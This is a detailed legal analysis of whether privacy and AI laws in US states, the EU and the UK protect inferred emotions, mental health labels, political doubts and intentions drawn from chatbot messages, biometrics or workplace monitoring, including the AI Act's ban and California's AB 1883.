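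Unlike Colorado's law, Washington's My Health My Data Act applies to companies of any size, so a start-up with 2,500 users would have to comply. The act does not cover employees' data, according to a summary by CCIA, a technology trade association (*Washington My Health My Data Act*, 2023), so it would not cover an employer inferring depression from a worker's voice.

The act could also protect ordinary emotions, because its list of health data includes biometric data, which covers face images and voice recordings from which software could extract an identifying template. If the woman makes video calls to her chatbot, the company needs her consent to use her face and voice data, or a reason tied to the service she asked for, and guessing her feelings is seldom necessary to run a video call. Her typed messages don't get this protection unless the company infers something about her health from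 them.

Nevada passed a similar law in 2023, though only the state can enforce it. Several other states, including Virginia and Texas, treat data "revealing" a mental health diagnosis as sensitive. That wording arguably covers an inferred diagnosis, but it is less explicit than Colorado's rule or Washington's act.

### Illinois: the scan, not the conclusion

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the best-known state biometric law because people can sue under it without proving harm beyond the violation itself. A company must get a written release before it collects a "biometric identifier", meaning a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same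 identifier in the same way.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act can regulate the first steps of emotion recognition, but not the resulting label, such as "sad". Software that maps the geometry of a person's face to measure a frown may be making a face scan. If so, the company needs that person's written release, whatever it plans to infer. But the act protects information based on a biometric identifier only if it is used to identify someone, and a mood doesn't identify anyone. Typed messages are even further outside the act's scope because it expressly excludes writing samples.

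Courts have had to decide how closely a scan must be tied to identity for Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act to apply. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover numerical "face signatures" because they could not identify anyone. A company that converts a face into a few scores for movements such as a raised eyebrow could make the same argument. But the act defines an identifier with a list that doesn't mention the purpose of the scan. In *Deyerler v. HireVue* (2024), a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss job applicants' claims over the company's video interviews. A company that measured only a few muscle movements would have a better defence than one that first mapped the whole face.

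Other biometric laws are no better suited to regulating inferences about mood. Texas's law covers the same kinds of identifier as Illinois's but leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Colorado's definition covers biometric identifiers only if someone uses them, or intends to use them, for identification, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* (2025) repeat that definition.

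### Four inferences

Suppose a chatbot company infers each of these things from a user's typed messages, and stores the result with the user's account.

| Inference | California | Colorado | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has depression | Personal information, and probably sensitive as health information | Sensitive data inference, so opt-in consent | Health data, so consent unless necessary for a service she requested |
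| She is sad this evening | Personal information | Ordinary personal data | Probably not covered |
| She doubts the party she has always voted for | Personal information, and probably not sensitive | Ordinary personal data | Not covered |
| He intends to resign on Friday | Personal information | Ordinary personal data | Not covered |

Illinois's biometric law covers none of the four, because the company scanned nobody's face and recorded nobody's voice.

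The hardest line to draw is between depression and sadness. Low mood is a symptom of depression, and Washington's definition of health status includes symptoms, so a company that logged a user's sadness every evening for a month would find it hard to deny that it was tracking her mental health. The argument is weaker for a single sad evening after a cancelled dinner. California's general definition of personal information covers anything a business can link to a person, and its list of inferences only gives examples, so a label for one evening need not describe a "psychological trend" to be covered. The woman could probably obtain the label, though the attorney general's two conditions leave the company some room to argue.

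The political doubt fits the word "attitudes" in California's list, but it would be sensitive there only if it revealed "religious or philosophical beliefs". A conversion to pacifism might qualify, while a loss of faith in one party's candidate probably would not. Neither Colorado's list of sensitive inferences nor Washington's health act includes political opinions. A company in either state could therefore infer the doubt without the consent required for sensitive information, even if the person had never told anyone about it.

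Who makes the inference matters most for the resignation. If the man's employer works out his plan from his messages at work, Colorado's privacy act does not help him, because it excludes people acting as employees. California's act covers workers. Regulations under the act state that an interest in other jobs is not "performance at work", so an employer cannot treat a forecast of who will quit as a measure of performance. The forecast still concerns his interests and predispositions, so the employer would need a risk assessment if it used systematic observation to make it. AB 1883, California's new law on workplace surveillance, would not stop the employer, because it forbids using AI surveillance tools to infer emotional states or collect neural data, and a plan to leave is neither.

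## Does European data protection law cover inferred mental states?

European data protection law covers almost every inference that a company links to an identifiable person, including a guess about her mood. It gives stronger protection, similar to what US states give sensitive data, only to inferences that reveal something on a fixed list, such as her health or political opinions. The list does not include ordinary emotions or private plans.

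The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to companies and public bodies of every size. It also binds companies outside Europe that offer services to people in the European Union (EU). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets the GDPR for national courts and developed its approach to inferences in cases about immigration files, an exam script and pharmacy orders.

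Suppose the woman who writes to her chatbot every evening lives in Lyon, and the company labels her "low mood". Her rights under the GDPR depend on whether the label is her personal data and, if so, whether it is "special category" data, the regulation's term for sensitive data.

### Is the label personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". *Digital Emotion Detection, Privacy, and the Law* points out that this leaves out emotion data that nobody can connect to a person, such as a count of how many shoppers smiled last week. The chatbot company knows whose account it is labelling, so the only doubt is whether a conclusion the company produced itself "relates to" the woman.

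An early ruling suggested that European data protection law might not cover inferred mental states. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal memos on their cases. Each memo listed facts about the applicant, such as nationality and religion, and analysed how immigration law applied to them. The Court held, under the GDPR's predecessor, that the facts were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that people have a right to see their data so that they can check it, and an applicant cannot check a legal analysis in that way. A company could argue by analogy that "low mood" is its own analysis of the woman's messages, and so is not her personal data.

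*Nowak* (2017) greatly weakened that argument. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his marked script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It read "any information" to include opinions and assessments, as long as their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The comments assessed Nowak's knowledge, existed to evaluate him and could affect his career. A mood label is about the woman in the same way, and the link is stronger if the company uses the label to decide what she sees.

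The GDPR may even cover an estimate that exists only in the model's activations, because it applies to any operation on personal data, however brief. California's attorney general instead asks whether a business used an inference to build a profile. An estimate of sadness that makes one reply gentler affects the woman, so it arguably relates to her, though she would again have no stored label to request.

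If a company stores a label it inferred about a person's mental state, European law lets her request a copy. It also lets her have the label erased in some circumstances, whereas California's right to deletion may not cover inferred information. The European right to take her data to a competitor is narrower, since it covers only data she "provided", which European regulators interpret as excluding inferences.

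Correcting the label is harder. The Court said in *Nowak* that a candidate cannot use data protection law to improve his answers after the exam. An examiner's comments would be inaccurate if, for example, they failed to record what the examiner thought. The chatbot company could say that its record is accurate in this sense because the software did estimate that her mood was low. She could reply that the label makes a factual claim about her that is false. Her reply is stronger if the company stores "low mood" than if it stores "estimated mood: low, 0.7". Even in the second case, the GDPR lets people complete a record with their own statement, so she could have her denial added.

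### How ordinary data becomes sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special category data unless an exception applies. This data covers a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. A company that wants to use it commercially will usually need the person's explicit consent.

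In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU held that Article 9 covers information that indirectly reveals sensitive facts, as well as information that is sensitive on its face, such as a diagnosis. OT ran a Lithuanian organisation that received public money, and an anti-corruption law required him to declare his private interests. The state ethics commission would have published most of the declaration online, including his partner's name. The name was not sensitive in itself, but readers could infer OT's sexual orientation from it.

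Article 9 of the GDPR refers to data "revealing" political opinions but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The CJEU accepted that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link between the data and the sensitive fact. However, the GDPR defines health data as including data that "reveal" a person's health status, so the Court declined to treat the categories differently. It added that Article 9 is meant to give people a high level of protection, which would fail if anyone could avoid the rules by publishing information that reveals a sensitive fact without stating it.

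*CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, warns companies that use machine learning that deleting the sensitive columns from a database may not be enough, because a model can infer the same facts from the remaining data. A company therefore has to check what its system infers as well as what it stores.

The Court applied this approach to online tracking in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook accounts with data about users' visits to other websites and apps without their consent. The Court held that Article 9 applies when such data can reveal a sensitive fact, as a visit to a gay dating site or a political party's website might. The article applies even if the revealed information is wrong or Meta was not trying to find it out. If a company collects sensitive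 and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set.

This reasoning could have large effects on chatbots, because some of the thousands of conversations a company stores will mention an illness or an election, even if the company never wanted that information. A wrong inference is also covered, so a person labelled as depressed could complain without having to prove that she is.

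*Lindenapotheke* (2024) concerned a German pharmacist who sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon. A rival pharmacist sued, arguing that the seller needed customers' explicit consent to handle data about their health. The Court held that a customer's name and order together count as health data because they allow a conclusion about someone's health, even if that conclusion is only probable. Its Advocate General, who gives it independent advice before it rules, had thought that an order revealed too little, because people also buy medicine for their families. The Court answered that such an order may reveal the other person's health instead.

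The Court has not said how probable the conclusion must be. In the earlier invented example, a user who mentions being awake at four in the morning has a 31% chance of being depressed. If that is enough, a remark about sleep could count as health data, and very little of what people write to a chatbot would be ordinary data. If it is not, the company needs a threshold, and no ruling provides one. The problem is much smaller once the company has drawn the inference, because a stored label of "depressed" reveals a health condition on its face, however likely it is to be right.

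Telling a chatbot about a sensitive matter does not remove the protection either. Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", which the Court considered in *Schrems v Meta* (2024). The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned at a public event that he is gay, and the Court held that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation, gathered outside Facebook, for personalised advertising. A private conversation with a chatbot is much less public than a remark at such an event.

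### Emotions and plans outside the list

Even when the evidence is indirect, the inference must fall within a listed category. It does so in two of the four cases compared earlier under US law.

- A label of depression is health data.
- Doubt about the party a woman has always voted for is a political opinion, so it gets special protection in the EU that it probably lacks in California, Colorado and Washington.
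- Sadness on a single evening after a cancelled dinner reveals no listed fact unless the context connects it to her health.
- A man's plan to resign on Friday reveals none either, although the GDPR, unlike Colorado's privacy act, protects him when his employer is the one making the inference.

Most beliefs are also outside the GDPR's list of specially protected data. The list includes "philosophical beliefs", but an expectation that house prices will fall would hardly count as one. Some other beliefs are covered because of what they reveal about a person. An inference that a man suspects his accountant is wrong would get no special protection, but the same inference about his doctor may reveal that he is having treatment, and the GDPR counts information about healthcare as health data.

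Under the GDPR, biometric data belongs to a special category only when a company uses it to identify someone uniquely, so software that infers emotion from a face or voice without identifying the person usually falls outside that category. *The Classification of Mind Data under the GDPR* (2025) concludes that data from systems that analyse text has no special protection unless it is associated with another protected category, and proposes adding "mind data" to the list of special categories.

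Brain data has no category of its own either. *Law, neuroscience, and authenticity by design* reports that EU law largely treats EEG recordings as ordinary personal data. If the woman's headband and her chatbot both produce the label "low mood", the GDPR therefore applies the same test to both labels, which is whether they reveal a listed fact. US neural data laws protect the two labels differently. Kiesow Cortez (2025), in *Neurotechnology and Privacy*, still judges that the GDPR covers neural data more effectively than the rules in many other regions, because its definitions are broad and its enforcement tools strong.

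Ordinary personal data is protected too. A company needs a legal basis for every use, and the most relevant ones here are consent, necessity for a contract, and "legitimate interests". The last lets a company use data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate aim that the person's own interests do not outweigh. In its 2023 ruling on Meta, the EU Court of Justice found that personalised advertising without consent failed this test, partly because users of a free social network could not reasonably expect it. A chatbot company that chose advertisements by users' mood would have an even weaker case for relying on legitimate interests.

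Hungary's data protection authority has applied the same test to emotions. In 2022 it ruled against Budapest Bank, which had used software to detect emotions in recorded customer calls and decide which unhappy callers to phone back. The bank relied on its legitimate interests, but it had not told callers about the analysis or given them a way to object. The authority found the practice unlawful without relying on the rules for special categories of data.

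The gap therefore matters most for uses that people might tolerate, such as adjusting a chatbot's tone or measuring customer satisfaction. For these uses, a company may be able to rely on legitimate interests instead of explicit consent.

### Ienca and Malgieri on mental data

*Mental data protection and the GDPR* (Ienca and Malgieri, 2022) is the most detailed study of this gap. It defines mental data as any data that someone can organise and process to infer a person's mental states. On this definition, a diary or a voice recording can be mental data, while a brain scan that shows only anatomy may not be. Ienca and Malgieri thought that software could already detect that someone is afraid, but not what they are afraid of. Given the evidence on faces and voices, this overstates what emotion recognition can do. For text, it underestimates what software can infer, because people who write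 at length often reveal what they are afraid of as well.

Ienca and Malgieri argue that whether data is sensitive depends on what it reveals in its context, and that the gap exists because Article 9's list of sensitive categories is too short. They were replying to Rainey and colleagues, who had argued that data becomes sensitive only if a company declares a sensitive purpose, such as healthcare, so a wellness app could escape Article 9 by describing itself as entertainment. The Court's rulings since then support Ienca and Malgieri, because under those rulings the company's aim is irrelevant.

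Some scholars argue that information showing someone to be healthy counts as health data, since the GDPR refers to a person's mental health status and not only to illness. A company that scored all its users for depression would then hold health data about every one of them, including those who scored zero. At one point they go further and say that mental health should include any cognitive process or affective state. That would close most of the gap in protection for inferred mental states, but it conflicts with their conclusion that emotions and moods are often not sensitive data. The narrower claim about scores that show good health is easier to defend because it stays closer to the GDPR's text.

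Like Solove, they doubt that even explicit consent protects people well. Someone may agree to have her concentration measured for her own benefit and then find that the company uses the results to target advertisements. The GDPR requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and forbids this reuse unless the new purpose is compatible with the original one. For mental data outside Article 9, they think a company's commercial interests will rarely outweigh the risks of manipulation and discrimination.

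Their main proposal relies on a duty that already exists. Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, and list the risks and safeguards. European regulators have published a list of warning signs, and as a rule two of them are enough to require an assessment. The company that labels the woman's mood would show several:

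- It scores or evaluates people.
- It monitors them systematically, evening after evening.
- It uses new technology whose social effects are uncertain.
- It handles intimate information, which counts here even if it is not on the Article 9 list.
- Some of its users may be vulnerable, for instance because they are ill.

Ienca and Malgieri call for a Mental Data Protection Impact Assessment, a version of the GDPR's data protection impact assessment designed around the risks of inferring mental states. Its advantage is that the duty depends on what a company does with the data, so it would apply equally to headbands, video calls and typed messages. It would also apply where no important decision follows. Article 22 of the GDPR limits automated decisions only when they have legal or similarly significant effects, and many products that infer moods make no such decisions.

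Impact assessments share a weakness with California's risk assessments, because in both the company judges itself. The GDPR does not require the company to publish the result, and the company must consult the regulator before processing the data only if a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. A thorough assessment might persuade the company not to infer moods at all, but it would not give the woman a right to refuse.

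### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a right that would let people challenge the inference itself. They argued that European law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data, because people have less control over the conclusions companies draw about them than over the information they provide, even though the conclusions often affect them more. They read *YS* and *Nowak* as evidence that the Court does not regard data protection law as a way to check whether an assessment is sound.

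Their right would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that nobody can easily verify, and that feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain three things:

1. why it is acceptable to draw the inference from this kind of data;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
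3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

A person could challenge an inference as unreasonable after it was made. Suppose a lender inferred impulsiveness from how an applicant types and used it to set her interest rate. The lender would have to justify using typing patterns, show that impulsiveness matters to repayment, and produce evidence that the method works.

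The main criticism is that "reasonable" leaves the hardest judgements to whoever applies the test. Statisticians can measure a model's error rate, but whether the way someone types is an acceptable basis for a loan decision is a moral and political question, and regulators and judges in different countries may answer it differently. Companies would not know in advance which inferences were lawful. Wachter and Mittelstadt expected standards to develop sector by sector, which is plausible for lending, where repayments eventually show whether a forecast was right. Standards for inferring moods would be harder to develop, because the only check is often the person's own account.

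A reliability test could also favour companies whose inferences are accurate, and accurate inferences can be the more serious intrusion on mental privacy. The woman may object to the label "low mood" because it is correct. Wachter and Mittelstadt's requirement that the source and purpose be acceptable answers this objection, but it is the vaguest part of their proposal.

European data protection law gives people some rights over automated decisions. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated process used her data. These rights help someone who is refused a loan because of her inferred mood, but they do little if the inference changes only which advertisements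 she sees, unless the effect on her is unusually serious.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. An earlier draft, leaked that month, would have limited several special categories to data that "directly" reveals a sensitive fact, which would have undone much of *OT* and *Lindenapotheke*. The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal.

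The published version focused on other parts of the GDPR. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacks reasonable means to identify the person. The chatbot company would not benefit directly, since it can identify its users. But if it removed their names and sent their messages to a contractor for emotion analysis, the contractor might fall outside the GDPR. The Court had already partly adopted this approach in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), which held that comments with the names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify who wrote them.

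The Commission also proposed letting companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, and letting them process special category data for that purpose in some circumstances. Companies would still have to try to keep sensitive data out and remove any they find, or at least stop it from appearing in the system's outputs. The proposal is therefore aimed at sensitive facts that remain in training data by accident, and would be a poor defence for a company that deliberately scored its users for depression.

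The EU's two main data protection bodies considered the new definition of personal data unacceptable in February 2026, according to the legal news site Lexgo. A compromise draft among the member states dropped the definition the same month. Latvia also objected to the AI exception, in comments published by the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. It argued that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

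EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data but would allow companies to use sensitive data for AI training and biometric verification, with safeguards. People would still be able to object when a company relies on legitimate interests to train AI on their data, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the agreement. The privacy group noyb said in *AI* that the agreement created "massive loopholes for AI".

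None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must settle its position before it can negotiate a final text with the governments. Rudl reported that Parliament expected to settle it in February 2027, but in early December *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Neither the Commission nor the governments have proposed adding emotions, intentions or neural data to Article 9, so neither version would close the gap.

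### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, so the woman would have broadly the same rights in the UK as in France. *YS* and *Nowak* predate Brexit and still bind most British courts. *OT* was decided after Brexit (Panopticon blog, *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU*, 2022), as were the rulings on Meta and the pharmacist. British courts may take these later rulings into account but do not have to follow them.

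The difference between UK and EU law could matter for uncertain inferences. Guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner has treated an educated guess, unlike a confident inference, as special category data mainly when an organisation intends to act on it. Under the EU Court of Justice's rulings on Meta, the organisation's aim is irrelevant. But the UK can extend the list of special categories more easily, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers add to it by regulation, with Parliament's approval. Ministers could then protect neural data or inferred emotions without a new act.

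## Which laws forbid inferring emotions?

Two laws forbid certain inferences about emotions even if the person consents. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, but the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. California's AB 1883, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer emotions, and its wording covers written messages too. Neither ban stops a chatbot company from inferring the emotions of users who are not its employees or students.

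Privacy laws usually let a company go ahead if the person consents. This works badly in employment, because workers may fear for their jobs if they refuse emotion monitoring. Both laws apply whether or not the worker consents.

### Europe's ban at work and in education

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices and places strict duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal did not ban inferring emotions. The European Parliament's 2023 version would have banned it in policing and border control as well, but the final act bans it only in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of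 its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The act's preamble justifies the ban on the grounds that the science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that employers and schools hold power over the people they would be monitoring.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain in detail what the ban covers. They are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the act means, but national regulators are likely to use them as a starting point.

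The Commission's definition of the workplace includes shops, vehicles and virtual spaces, and the ban protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. An employer may not infer candidates' emotions during recruitment, or monitor a team's emotional tone from faces and voices in video meetings. A call centre may not track its agents' anger through webcams and voice analysis, but it may track its customers' anger this way, for instance to help agents cope with angry callers. If a European hospital used a tool like the one Kaiser tested on its nurses and patients, the ban could protect the nurses but not the patients.

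The guidelines also let a call centre use emotion recognition to train its agents, provided that the results never reach the personnel department or affect anyone's assessment or promotion. The legal basis for this permission is weak, because the act makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

A school may not use AI to infer students' interest or attention from their faces, as the school in Hangzhou did. It may track students' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are looking at forbidden notes, but it may not track them to detect anxiety. A school also may not require students to use a language-learning app that recognises emotions, though people may download the same app at home.

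Whether the ban applies depends on what the software concludes. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but software that concludes they are happy is inferring an emotion. The preamble adds that smile detection is also covered if someone uses it to infer an emotion, so it is unclear whether a manager may infer happiness from the count herself. Employers cannot avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, since the Commission treats "an angry attitude" as an emotion. The ban does not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, so software that warns tired drivers is outside it.

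The ban's text mentions only emotions, but the Commission extends it to intentions. On that reading, an employer could not use software that analyses an employee's voice to infer whether they intend to resign.

### Why written text falls outside the European ban

The ban refers to "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" and does not mention biometric data. Elsewhere, the act defines an "emotion recognition system" as AI that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Commission applies that definition to the ban as well, so that the ban and the act's other rules on emotion recognition have a similar scope.

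In one of its examples, a system that infers emotions from written text to determine an article's style or tone is outside the ban because text is not biometric data. In another, the ban covers a system that infers emotions from keystrokes, because the way a person types is bodily behaviour. An employer could therefore use a language model to infer from staff messages who is unhappy, but could not infer this from how fast they typed.

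The first example is easy, since an article's tone may have little to do with its writer's mood. But the guidelines also exclude all systems that infer emotions without biometric data, which would include systems that read staff messages for signs of distress.

The Commission's reading is the likelier one because the preamble describes the danger as coming from systems that work from biometric data. A ban without that limit might also catch an email program that warns a worker that her draft sounds angry. But a worker who challenged the Commission's reading would have a serious case. Legislators had a defined term available and did not use it in the ban, and lawyers usually assume that different words have different meanings. The reasons for the ban also apply to text, since an employer has the same power over workers whether it analyses their faces or their messages, and inferring emotions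 from text is unreliable too.

Speech is harder to classify because pitch and pace are biometric but a transcript is text. A call centre could transcribe its calls, have a language model rate each agent's mood from the words alone, and argue that the ban does not apply. The guidelines do not address transcripts. A regulator might see this as an attempt to evade the ban, since the employer starts with a recording of the agent's voice.

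The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR, because it doesn't require that the data can identify the person. The Commission lists heartbeats, eye tracking and EEG as possible sources of such data. An employer that inferred its workers' moods from EEG headbands would therefore break the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work, even if it used the recordings for nothing else.

### The medical and safety exceptions

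The EU AI Act allows an employer or school to infer emotions for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. A system that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions qualifies as medical. Software that detects burnout or depression among staff does not, and neither does general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. The Commission expects systems for therapeutic use to be certified medical devices.

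Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not count. An employer may monitor stress or lack of concentration where these create a specific danger, such as when someone works with dangerous machines or chemicals, but may not use the results to judge that person's performance. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion beforehand.

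EU countries may protect workers more strictly, for example by removing the medical exception at work.

### The rules for shops, advertisers and chatbots

Outside work and education, the AI Act generally permits emotion recognition but regulates it. The Commission's examples of lawful uses include billboards that choose advertisements based on passers-by's emotions, and online marketing that analyses customers' voices or typing. The act classes such systems as high-risk, so their developers must, among other things, manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Article 50(3) also requires the company using the system to tell people that it is operating.

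The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both sets of duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so those duties may apply later than the original date. The proposal did not change the ban.

These duties also depend on biometric data. If the woman in Lyon types to her chatbot, software that infers her mood from her words is not an emotion recognition system, so the company does not have to tell her about it under Article 50(3). The company would have to tell her if she switched to video calls and the software analysed her face. It could avoid the duty by analysing only her words, and earlier experiments suggest that it might lose little accuracy.

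The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation could still apply to typed conversations, because they do not require biometric data. They cover AI that distorts people's behaviour through deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that inferred that a user was severely depressed and pressed her to spend her savings might break these rules. Only inferring her depression, or using that inference to choose an ordinary advertisement, probably would not.

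### Does California's law cover written messages?

AB 1883 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state", or for collecting neural data. It applies to employers of every size and to state and local government employers.

Suppose an employer runs its staff's emails and Slack messages through a language model to find out who is angry with management. The final text of AB 1883 appears to cover this, because each element of the ban is present:

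- A surveillance tool is any system that collects or helps to collect employee "communications", among other things, by means other than a person's direct observation.
- The law's definition of artificial intelligence covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which describes a language model.
- The employer is using the tool on employees, and its purpose is to infer an emotional state.

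The law does not require the inference to come from biometric data, and the bill's history supports this reading. Its first version banned "emotion recognition technology", which it defined as AI that analyses a worker's "biometric data and physical state", such as facial expressions and heart rate. In April 2026 Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, who wrote the bill, replaced this with a ban on inferring emotional state from any source. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the new wording as "largely technology neutral".

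An employer could reply that legislators had faces and voices in mind, since the official analysis of the final bill still describes emotion recognition as using biometric data. But that passage only gives examples, and courts start with the words of the statute. Public employers opposing the bill warned that its definition of surveillance tools included Microsoft Teams and Slack. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg also considers the key definitions broad in *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*.

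How far the law covers messages will depend more on what counts as an emotional state. The Assembly committee quoted a description of Teramind, a monitoring product that lets companies set alerts for "toxic communication tone or language". An employer could argue that such an alert describes the message, not the writer's feelings. That is plausible if the software checks for forbidden words, but much less so if it reports that an employee is hostile. Depression is also an uncertain case, because an employer might call it a health condition. But software would usually have to infer a persistent low mood first, which is an emotional state.

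The better reading is that call centre software analysing only the caller does not break the law, because it is not operating "on employees". A tool that records agents and infers callers' moods might seem to break it, since the law refers to "an individual's" emotional state, which could include a customer's. Software that analyses both sides of a call is plainly operating "on employees".

A late change protects ordinary office software. From July until 21 August, the bill would have banned any AI surveillance tool "capable of" inferring emotions. Almost any language model can do this if asked, so an email assistant that only summarised messages could have been unlawful. The final law instead bans using a tool to infer emotions.

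California's ban has no medical exception. If an employer offers its staff a mental health chatbot that collects their communications and infers their emotions, the chatbot fits the wording of the ban. An employer that never sees the conversations or emotion scores could argue that it is not using a surveillance tool, but the law does not settle this.

It is also unclear whether the safety exception lets employers infer emotions. The law lets employers use surveillance tools for safety, "or otherwise" if the tool falls outside the ban. If that condition applies only to "otherwise", employers may infer emotions whenever the purpose is safety. If it also applies to safety tools, those tools are lawful only if they neither infer emotions nor collect neural data. The stricter reading matches what the Assembly committee wrote in April, when the safety exception expressly excluded AI that made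 emotional inferences. Legislators deleted that exclusion in July, which favours the broader reading.

The committee's example of neural data collection was SmartCap, an EEG headband that detects fatigue in miners. The strict reading would prohibit it. The generous reading would permit it, but might also let an employer justify constantly monitoring workers' anger as a way to prevent violence, without the limits on necessity that the Commission sets in Europe.

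### What the legislature cut

Bryan had introduced a broader surveillance bill in 2025, AB 1221, which failed in committee. AB 1883 began in February 2026 as a narrower bill and lost most of its remaining provisions on the way to the governor:

- In May, legislators narrowed a near-total ban on facial recognition to a ban on using it to fire, discipline or deactivate workers. They also added an exemption for aviation and defence work where a federal rule or contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.
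- In July, they limited the bill to tools that use AI and deleted what remained of the facial recognition ban. They also deleted the bans on drawing inferences from a worker's gait, on inferring protected characteristics such as religion or disability, and on inferring who was taking part in legally protected activity, such as organising a union.
- On 13 August, they removed independent contractors and the right of workers and unions to sue for violations.
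- On 21 August, they dropped "capable of", and changed the rule that the state's Labor Commissioner "shall" enforce the law to "may".

The Assembly gave final approval on 30 August by 56 votes to 8, and the governor signed the bill on 30 September.

Deleting protected activity from AB 1883 removed a rule about what workers intend. Supporters had pointed to Perceptyx, a company that analyses employee surveys and said it could produce a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups were most likely to unionise. Such an index predicts plans and beliefs, so AB 1883 does not forbid it, though other labour laws may restrict how an employer uses it.

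Removing workers' right to sue leaves enforcement mainly to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. An employer may have to pay up to $500 for each violation. The first version set the penalty at $500 "per employee", but legislators deleted those words in April. Under that version, a call centre that scored 200 agents' emotions might have faced a $100,000 penalty. It could now argue that it committed a single violation. Workers may still be able to sue on the state's behalf. The Senate Appropriations Committee pointed out that another state law lets employees do this for some Labor Code penalties, and AB 1883 still lists employees among those who can recover its penalty.

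### The arguments over AB 1883

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that AI changes surveillance because software can analyse every worker's expression and tone all day, while a supervisor can look at only a few screens at once. The federation also warned that software trained on biased examples could label some ways of speaking "aggressive", a concern consistent with research on emotion labels and race.

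Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that a separate workplace law would fill a gap in California's consumer privacy act, which does not cover government employers or many small companies. It also argued that workers sell their services and not access to their feelings. This second argument does not depend on how accurate emotion recognition is.

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that a blanket ban would block useful tools, such as vehicle safety systems and software that detects shouting, calls for help or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. They preferred limits on how employers use the results, for instance in dismissals. The final law leaves room for many of these tools, since software can detect a shout without inferring anger. A limit on dismissals alone would miss part of the harm. The Senate's privacy committee cited Cornell research in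 which people monitored by AI complained more and felt less autonomy than those monitored by humans, although they objected less when the monitoring was meant to help them improve.

That finding gives employers their best argument against the California law. A tool that privately helps a nervous agent sound calmer may be welcome, and the Commission would allow it in Europe, but California's law has no exception for training. Such an exception would be easy to abuse, because an employer could call a tool coaching even if it reported to supervisors, as the unions say MetLife's did.

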